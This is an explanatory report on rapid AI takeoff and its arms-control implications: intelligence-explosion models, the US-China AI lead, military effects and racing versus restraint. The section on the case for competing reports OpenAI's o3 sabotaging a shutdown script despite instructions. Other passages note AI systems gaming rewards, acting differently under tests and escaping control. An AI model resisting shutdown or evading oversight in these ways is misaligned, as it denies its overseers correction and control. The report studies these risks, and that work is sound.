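# Arms control and national security under a rapid AI takeoff

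## What is a rapid AI takeoff, and why is it an arms-control question?

A rapid AI takeoff is a rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) from about human level to far beyond it within months or a few years. It has not happened, and researchers disagree about whether it can. Most who believe it is possible expect it to begin when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which are then better at doing the next round of research. I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion.

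Two terms mark the ends of the climb. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Since September 2026 US officials have also used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so a speech on the subject may have nothing to do with a takeoff.)

Developers train an AI model by running a very large computation over data to adjust the model's weights. These are a long list of numbers that holds everything the model has learned, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. The computation runs on AI chips, specialised processors that fill data centres. A common unit for their computing power is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Most proposed limits on AI are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations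 (FLOP) that go into training a model.

Arms control means limits that states agree to place on the number, quality, testing or use of weapons, or on the means to make them. Verification means checking that the parties keep to the agreement. AI is an awkward fit for arms control because it is a dual-use technology, with civilian as well as military uses, and because what states might want to limit is a research process that happens mostly inside private companies. Whether states have reason to try depends a good deal on how likely a takeoff is and how fast it would go.

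### How AI research could feed on itself

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is the fullest recent treatment of a rapid takeoff. Its 22 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper distinguishes progress in hardware from progress in software. Making better or more chips requires factories and data centres that take years to build, whereas improving algorithms, training data and code requires no construction, and a lab can use the improved system for further research almost immediately. The paper therefore focuses on an explosion driven by software, on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

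The loop begins when AI systems take over research tasks. A developer can run many copies of a model at once, so this greatly increases its research labour. The copies then find improvements to the models. Some reduce the computing power each copy needs, so the same chips can run more copies, while others make each copy better at research. Either way, the next round starts with more research labour than the last.

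AI systems could supply the labour of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's systems, which may be optimistic.

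AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, according to company figures reported in the same paper. The same figures show that in March 2026 AI was doing just 1% of the company's research and development work without close human oversight, and that by August it was doing 26%. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remain well behind them in judging which goals to pursue. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will be completing research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

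### The returns to research effort

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed ever more research labour to keep improving at the same rate. Progress in the loop therefore depends on how fast the research workforce grows relative to the difficulty of new discoveries, a balance measured by the returns to research effort, *r*. If *r* is below 1, progress fades; if it is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate; and if it is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there.

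Chan and colleagues derive this from an equation that economists use for innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour adds to progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because better software means more or better automated researchers. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so it rises over time if λ is larger than β, which is the same as *r* = λ/β being greater than 1.

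The values for *r* come from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, which is roughly today's pace for software alone, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation starts at full automation and assumes that *r* holds steady and no other bottleneck appears.

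The estimate is uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade. Computing power was also growing fast in the years the data cover, and some gains credited to better software may have come from it, which would make the estimates of *r* too high. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, a crude proxy that could err in either direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and including them would raise *r*.

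The value of λ is also somewhat doubtful. In the standard growth model, as Ord describes it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. An average of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. If λ were 1 and *r* kept the same value, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months by the same arithmetic. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, *r* would fall just below 1 and there would be no acceleration. Neither variant is a better estimate than the original, but they show that the result depends heavily on a few uncertain exponents.

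### What could slow the loop

Compute is probably the most serious of the other frictions, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. If useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible, however many automated researchers there are. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way. Small experiments are sometimes poor predictors of what will work at large scale, though researchers have already extrapolated successfully from very small ones.

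Data could also run short. Internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, and people may have little to teach systems that outperform them. In mathematics and programming, developers have worked around this by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an automated researcher can quickly see whether a change helped, but it suits biology much less.

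Some research tasks may resist automation and delay the rest. A theoretical model by Davidson and others, which covers hardware as well as software, finds that fast enough automation could overcome such bottlenecks, but there is no good evidence on which tasks will be bottlenecks or how much delay they would cause. Training time could also slow progress. A large training run can last three months or more, and even more capable researchers would have to wait for it to finish unless they could get similar gains by improving an existing model or making training more efficient.

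Ord builds a more general argument on this last point. In the smooth equation above, software quality reaches infinity at a finite date if *r* is greater than 1. (Ord defines *r* slightly differently, as 1 + λ − β, but the two definitions cross 1 at the same place.) Real feedback comes in rounds. If the length of a round, which Ord calls the generation time, cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and capability stays finite however large the gain per round. Capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough. They do in an old thought experiment by Ray Solomonoff, in which automated engineers take two years to double the speed of computers, and therefore one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely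 that generation times could shrink that far.

This scepticism is limited, because growth can still be faster than exponential when rounds have a fixed length. Ord treats that as the default outcome if each round's gain rises more than in proportion to the capability already reached. If each round took three months, there would be four a year, and the danger would depend on how much each one added. Ord also notes that models of this kind mostly track the efficiency of AI labour, so they describe an explosion in the quantity of research work but do not model the growth of intelligence itself.

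Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up other technologies very much, because physical experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time. AI might also become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics or hacking, long before it does so in all of them.

### What the labs' own data show

The best measurement so far of AI speeding up AI research covers a single company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warned that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or to 3, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's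 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, recursive self-improvement, is another name for the loop). On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. With a lot of uncertainty, it attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the share as about 80%. In informal polls, staff estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which METR regarded as very weak evidence. The index may also overstate the models' abilities, since it covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months,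 but it was not confident about this, having changed its mind several times during the work.

Outsiders cannot check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other developers a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). States trying to reassure each other about their AI projects would face a more severe version of this problem.

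Five days after METR's report, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in preparation for a stock-market listing and declared that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this declaration on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. One day before the filing, Anthropic had published a safety document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

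This evidence doesn't establish the value of *r*, because METR measured people working with AI assistants, whereas *r* describes what happens once AI does all the research. The pace could also double once whether or not the gains would go on to compound. The evidence does suggest that the acceleration could begin before full automation. METR (2026) had made that point in May, when it criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility.

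### From research speed to arms control

The question of treaties predates all of this evidence. Some writers had wanted regulation to slow AI down, while others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, sometimes citing failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) took up this dispute and asked how far the nuclear comparison holds. Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong identified three ways a race to an intelligence explosion would differ from the race to the atomic bomb.

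One reason a rapid takeoff is an arms-control question is that it could turn a small lead in research into a very large military gap. Shulman and Armstrong were thinking mainly of the rate of progress rather than of drones or other automated weapons, since a state slightly behind in those can still deter its rivals with older arms, including nuclear ones. A rival four months behind today lacks four months of progress. If the leader were moving ten times as fast, the same delay would amount to more than three years of progress at today's pace. The first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and delays of that length during an intelligence explosion could leave the laggards many generations of technology behind.

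Developing advanced AI might itself cause a catastrophe, whereas nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly when someone uses them. An AI system might behave well under testing while it is weak and cause great harm once it is powerful. The scientists of the Manhattan Project considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but calculated that this was extremely improbable, so we have little historical evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a real risk of that kind. The whole world would share the risk from AI while the winner of the race kept most of the benefit. This gives each competitor a reason to sacrifice safety for speed, and makes the most optimistic or careless one the most likely to lead.

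Verification and enforcement would also be harder. A bomb requires rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment, whereas Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research required only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor both across a country's whole territory. Sanctions would also be less of a threat, because a state that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them. The claim that AI research doesn't need large equipment is now less true, because leading AI companies spend a larger share of US national income than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, and data centres on that scale are hard to hide. But a software-driven explosion would run on chips that its owner already has, so a ban on building more of them would not necessarily prevent it.

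Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to agree to do so. Deterrence can usually contain the threat from one more nuclear power, whereas an uncontrolled intelligence explosion puts every state at risk, either from an accident or from domination by the winner. But the potential economic and medical gains from AI are enormous, and the two doubted that governments would accept an outright ban without strong evidence of a very high near-term risk. They thought an agreement to develop AI more slowly and share the benefits was more promising. They also raised the possibility that a country with a decisive lead might use early AI systems to enforce safety rules on everyone else, though its rivals would have reason to fear this.

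The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence are among the backers of a statement, reprinted by Anthropic's Jack Clark, which warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unless others do. Chan and colleagues write that if one state seemed likely to turn a modest lead into a decisive one, its rivals could threaten or take preemptive action. They want governments to negotiate agreements against destabilising AI development, fund research on verification, and make clear whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated research. They want this done in advance because progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking.

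## Could a short lead in AI become military dominance?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Some researchers think a rapid takeoff could give a state this advantage, and their argument has several premises. One state must be ahead when AI research starts to accelerate, and its rivals must be unable to catch up by copying or stealing its technology. The acceleration must turn its head start into a large technological gap. The state must then build the technology into working forces while the gap lasts, and those forces must overcome the weapons its rivals already have, including nuclear ones.

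The state must also keep control of its own AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself dominate everyone, including the state that built it. Most versions of the argument assume the state will keep control, which makes dominance seem easier to achieve.

### How far ahead is the United States?

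Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. Its data end in December 2025, but other estimates are similar. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a gap of six and a half months as of December.

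Some reports suggest a much smaller lead. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the scores of the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model released in July by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had nearly erased the US lead.

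However, a small difference in scores can take months to close, and Chinese models do better on public tests than on private ones. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Kimi K3 also looked weaker when CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model never ran code of its choice on the target in 41 tasks, whereas the best US models did so in 20 on average.

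A reasonable estimate of the US lead over China in released models is six or seven months. The true lead is probably somewhat longer, because US labs often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months for this.

### Could rivals copy or steal their way level?

The US lead is short given that top US labs have about 16 times as much AI computing power as China's. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that on past trends this advantage alone should give US labs a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk. The institute thinks Chinese labs make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The practice is widespread. According to LawAI, Anthropic reported in February that three Chinese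 labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

It is less certain how much distillation helps, because the estimate relies on scarce evidence. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that it gives training a useful start but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* identifies three ways for labs with less compute to keep up: finding better algorithms faster than their rivals, replicating the leaders' innovations, and training on the leaders' outputs, which is distillation. Only the first gives them a chance of overtaking the leaders.

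Distillation also requires access to the leader's models, so followers would lose this source of progress if the leader kept its best systems to itself during an intelligence explosion. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the US at all. The gap may already be growing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, it could reach nine months as US labs block distillation and Washington restricts Chinese firms' ability to rent advanced chips.

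A rival that stole the leader's model weights could close the gap in models almost immediately. But if it had only a sixteenth of the leader's chips, it could run only about a sixteenth as many automated researchers, so the leader would start to pull ahead again unless the thefts continued.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, do less to close the gap between the two leading countries, since the best US models are not among them, but they do spread abilities to everyone else. In July AISI found the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the tests). Barry's more recent estimate of the same gap is six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

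### What would six months be worth?

If the leader's AI is improving at ten times the earlier pace, a rival six months behind on the same path is behind by what would have been five years of progress at the old pace. A 13-month lead would equal almost 11 years.

This assumes that the leader has been progressing ten times as fast for the whole six months. In the previous section's illustrative calculation, software progress takes about 17 months to speed up that much. A rival six months behind would be only about two years behind, measured at the old pace, when the leader reached the tenfold pace, because the leader would have been slower for most of the preceding six months. The gap would approach five years only if the fast pace continued.

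The rival would reach the leader's present position in six months if it could follow the same path. The leader would hold any particular advantage for only six months, though it would keep gaining new ones. If the leader's progress levelled off, the rival would catch up. A rival that couldn't start its own intelligence explosion would fare much worse, falling another nine years behind for every year the leader kept going at ten times the old pace.

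### How much of that would reach weapons?

Five years of AI progress is not the same as five years of progress in weapons, a difference the political scientist James Fearon discusses in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. An AI might have a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but someone would still have to set up factories and production processes, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the swarm. More intelligence doesn't remove the conflicting preferences and private information of the people making those decisions.

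Suppose a weapon takes ten years to go from idea to service, with two years of research and eight of testing, factory building, procurement and training. Doing the research ten times as fast would cut the total to 8.2 years, so the whole process would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

AI might also shorten the other eight years by running factories or replacing some tests with simulations, and a frightened government could drop many of its procurement rules. Fearon suggests that the most important military effects may come from using AI to make a country's defence industry radically more efficient. He sees this as largely a political and organisational problem.

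Slow manufacturing on both sides would delay the military gap but not prevent it, because the leader would still be building from better designs. The rival, however, would have years to prepare countermeasures, continue its own research and steal what it could. The leader would gain an advantage much sooner in weapons made of software.

### How fast did hacking ability move in 2026?

Hacking is the best-documented example. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network, in April 2026. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would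 solve it.

On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of about 15 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, had failed every time.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them access to internal systems that they should have had to break into. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any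 well-defended organisation.

Even so, a military-relevant ability had improved a great deal in eight months without anyone having to build a factory first. The ability also spread quickly. Kimi K3, released about three months after Mythos Preview, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The UK cyber centre expects open-weight models to match the newer result during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A state hoping to exploit a lead in hacking might therefore have months rather than years to do so.

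Fearon thinks that if only one side could disable its opponent's military networks, this could greatly help its conventional operations, at least briefly. If both sides could do this, neither could be sure its own systems would work, which might make them more reluctant to start a war.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle to dominance. A nuclear state deters attack by making sure enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker's cities. The attacker could remove that threat only if AI helped it find the surviving submarines and mobile launchers, block their missiles, or disable the command systems that would order retaliation.

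Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could do any of these reliably. A disarming strike has to destroy many hidden targets almost simultaneously, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. If an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, at least one launcher would survive 63% of the time. With a 99.9% chance for each, at least one would still survive about 10% of the time. The defender can make the attacker's task harder with decoys and random movements. If sensors could detect submarines throughout the oceans, the US, Russia and China could put missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters.

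Fearon thinks near-perfect missile defence is even less likely. An opponent can overwhelm interceptors with decoys and with missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid them by smuggling bombs into cities or sending bombs into ports on underwater drones. A state can protect its command systems by disconnecting them more thoroughly from outside networks and using printed random codes for the messages it still has to transmit. An attack on these systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

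If these countermeasures hold, even an enormous economic and technological lead would not make it safe to invade a nuclear state. North Korea has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares wars between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. Confrontations between nuclear powers are more like auctions in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more.

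Fearon allows that his argument would fail against an AI capable of something like mass mind control, but considers that fanciful. A more practical difficulty is that in a rapid takeoff, a threatened state might have only months to respond. Fearon expects it to respond, but says that how quickly and effectively it did so would depend on politics and organisation. The sensors and interceptors needed to exploit a breakthrough would also take time to build, which gives the defender some protection. A short lead seems most dangerous if it allows an attack on command systems, which might need little new hardware. The Zero Energy result provides little evidence about this case, because nuclear command systems are already partly isolated and monitored by people.

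The countermeasures are also dangerous. Fearon acknowledges that restoring deterrence could involve costly and risky arms racing. If states hid nuclear bombs in each other's cities, or launched missiles they couldn't redirect, the world would be less safe than it is now, even if nobody achieved dominance.

### What could a lead achieve short of dominance?

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers will not risk annihilation over every dispute. Fearon therefore accepts that early users of AI on the battlefield might seize territory from a non-nuclear state, or marginal territory from a nuclear one. For instance, better targeting could help China disable US forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will generally favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers are exposed when they cross open ground. He worries more about individuals and small groups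 using AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, identifies five ways AGI could shift the balance between the US and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control, and the political effects of the other four. None of them makes dominance automatic, because AGI would have to perform particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and some attempts to turn it into power would fail.

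CNAS considers four situations: both the US and China are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, or both have it. The governments face different choices in each, but they may not know which situation they are in, since AGI might arrive gradually or out of sight. CNAS also doubts that China is focused on AGI in the way Silicon Valley is, though AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. It recommends that the US plan to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. This implies that being second matters, but also that the second state would still have time to act.

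### Why the belief matters even if it is false

Governments act on what they expect AI to do, and nobody can test a claim about superintelligence in advance. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House volume, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than when it arrives or what it can do. Leaders who think a rival is about to become invincible may consider a preventive attack, even if the rival could never have disarmed them. Mueller adds that China's leaders might feel no such pressure and be content to let the US go first, then copy what works.

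States have reacted before to threats that may never become real. US missile defences are far from perfect, but Russian concern about them appears to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can avoid them. Rendall and colleagues warn that in a crisis, even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a state quicker to fire. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two rivals could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win.

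The volume's contributors disagree about whether moving faster would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, and that a faster and more transparent race could shorten it. Miles Brundage replies that racing makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, which is hard to achieve while labs keep their best models in-house and redact evidence about how fast they are progressing.

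Belief in a decisive lead has already influenced policy advice. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. But it is hard to say how large a lead would make the US feel safe. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington and getting no clear answer. Chinese models had trailed American ones in evaluation after evaluation over the previous year, yet people kept saying that China was catching up.

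## Is a country safer competing or agreeing to slow down?

Both courses are dangerous in a rapid takeoff. A state that slows down may fall under the power of a rival that doesn't, and a state that races may lose control of what it builds. Which danger is greater depends mainly on how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be to come second, and whether the rival would keep an agreement. Advocates of competition and restraint disagree about policy mostly because they answer those questions very differently.

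### The case for competing

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the bluntest case for competing. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They think it is a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. The same model can draft a contract, write phishing emails and help design a protein, and an inspector could not tell these uses apart by counting models. States are competing over computing power, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think none of these is well suited to inspections or caps.

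They also expect only the American side to comply. American courts enforce treaties, so US companies would mostly obey an AI agreement, but the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. As precedents, they cite the Versailles Treaty, which Germany violated while the other signatories looked on, and the Soviet record on nuclear arms control. They add that a party that cheats keeps learning about the restricted weapons after an honest party has stopped.

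China also trails in advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so Dodge and Hochberg think China would gain from slowing everyone else down while it sped up. They see the rivalry as fundamentally political, since the US and China want different world orders, and they think an agreement about technology wouldn't change that. They therefore want the US to go as fast as possible.

The claim that a slowdown favours China relies heavily on the prediction that China would cheat. If both sides complied, the effect would depend on what they had agreed. A ceiling on capability would let China catch up with the US, but an equal freeze would preserve the gap. A pause by the US alone would harm the US most because its lead is so short, though Chinese labs would also have less to copy.

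Dodge and Hochberg say much less about losing control of AI, although they describe evidence for the danger. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script that was meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. It still did so in seven of 100 when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is extremely important. They don't explain why the US could safely build them at full speed. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this evidence and the category-error argument, from ideas that came out of a conversation with one of them.)

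### Export controls and a secure lead

Dodge and Hochberg's alternative to a treaty is to deny rivals the inputs to AI. The US and its allies control most of the tools for making advanced chips, much of the intellectual property and many of the trained engineers. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that these chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years. They want strict export controls on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, covering chips, remote access to chips, software and the movement of skilled people.

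Export controls have a big advantage over a treaty because they don't need the rival's consent, but people get around them. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of public tenders found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. After OpenAI barred customers in China, some continued to use its models through Microsoft's cloud. The US government has also loosened the rules, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

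This evidence counts against the category-error argument. Export controls work only if someone knows where the chips are and who is using them, and an AI treaty would need much of the same information. If nobody could monitor computing power, Dodge and Hochberg's own policy would fail too. The remaining difference is that an exporter can check its own customers, whereas treaty inspectors would need access to a rival's territory.

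Some advocates want a lead because it could make AI development safer. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a June 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the US and its democratic allies need a healthy lead to have a margin for error around the arrival of superintelligence. The leader could use part of its lead to do extra safety work. He also sees American leadership as the only realistic route to an agreement that stops superintelligence from spreading.

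Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in this plan. It assumes that China would not attack while the US pulled ahead, and that the US could then intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. Washington would have to want a safety agreement by then, but an American monopoly on superintelligence could also tempt a would-be dictator at home. The size of the lead is another problem, since a six-month lead allows a pause of six months at most.

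### Preparing to come second

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the US neither try to win the race to AGI nor restrict its pace. Frelinger and Mueller consider an all-out race dangerous because it rests on the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the US to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop counters to AI-enabled weapons its adversaries might field. This is meant to deter conflict and avoid disaster however the technology develops, while keeping as many options open as possible.

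They draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Missile submarines, for example, made a first strike much less attractive without making their owner dominant. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes the related argument that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a competitive AI strategy.

Rideout doesn't require the US to trust China, and it would be useful whether a takeoff is fast or slow. But resilience against a rival's weapons does little to keep a state's own AI under control, and a rapid takeoff might leave too little time to develop the counters. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), states deter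 each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues think a race to superintelligence would expose the US to three dangers: being overtaken, war, and losing control of AI.

At most one state can win, and it might not be the US. By racing, the US could also provoke the competition it means to win. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now racing towards superintelligence, since neither country shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that actors associated with the US have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing. However, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, which is some evidence of a race, though it is one company's plan and not a national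 programme.

A race could make war more likely by speeding up military AI and leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker state that thought it was falling behind might let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Hackers could also secretly compromise a state's defences, so it might enter a confrontation without knowing how weak it was. Rendall and colleagues worry about Taiwan in particular, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the US and China.

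The danger of losing control comes from the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. During training, developers reward a system for behaviour that looks right, but capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Many can also detect tests, and some behave differently during them. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or more.

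Racing would leave less time to solve this problem. It would also draw people and money away from safety research and make it harder for rivals to work on safety together. Some developers may take few precautions. A 2020 study counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

The argument for slowing down depends mostly on the danger of losing control of AI, because winning the race is worth nothing to a state whose own AI has taken over. The other two dangers are weaker reasons to slow down. Advocates of racing also fear being overtaken, but they treat it as the reason to race, and a state could accept some added risk of war if it thought that losing would be worse.

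Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that states might refuse the monitoring an agreement would need, and that better algorithms will probably make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. They have more hope for shared safety research, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the US told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. States could share alignment methods in the same way, even while competing.

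### Why knowing more about a rival can raise the danger

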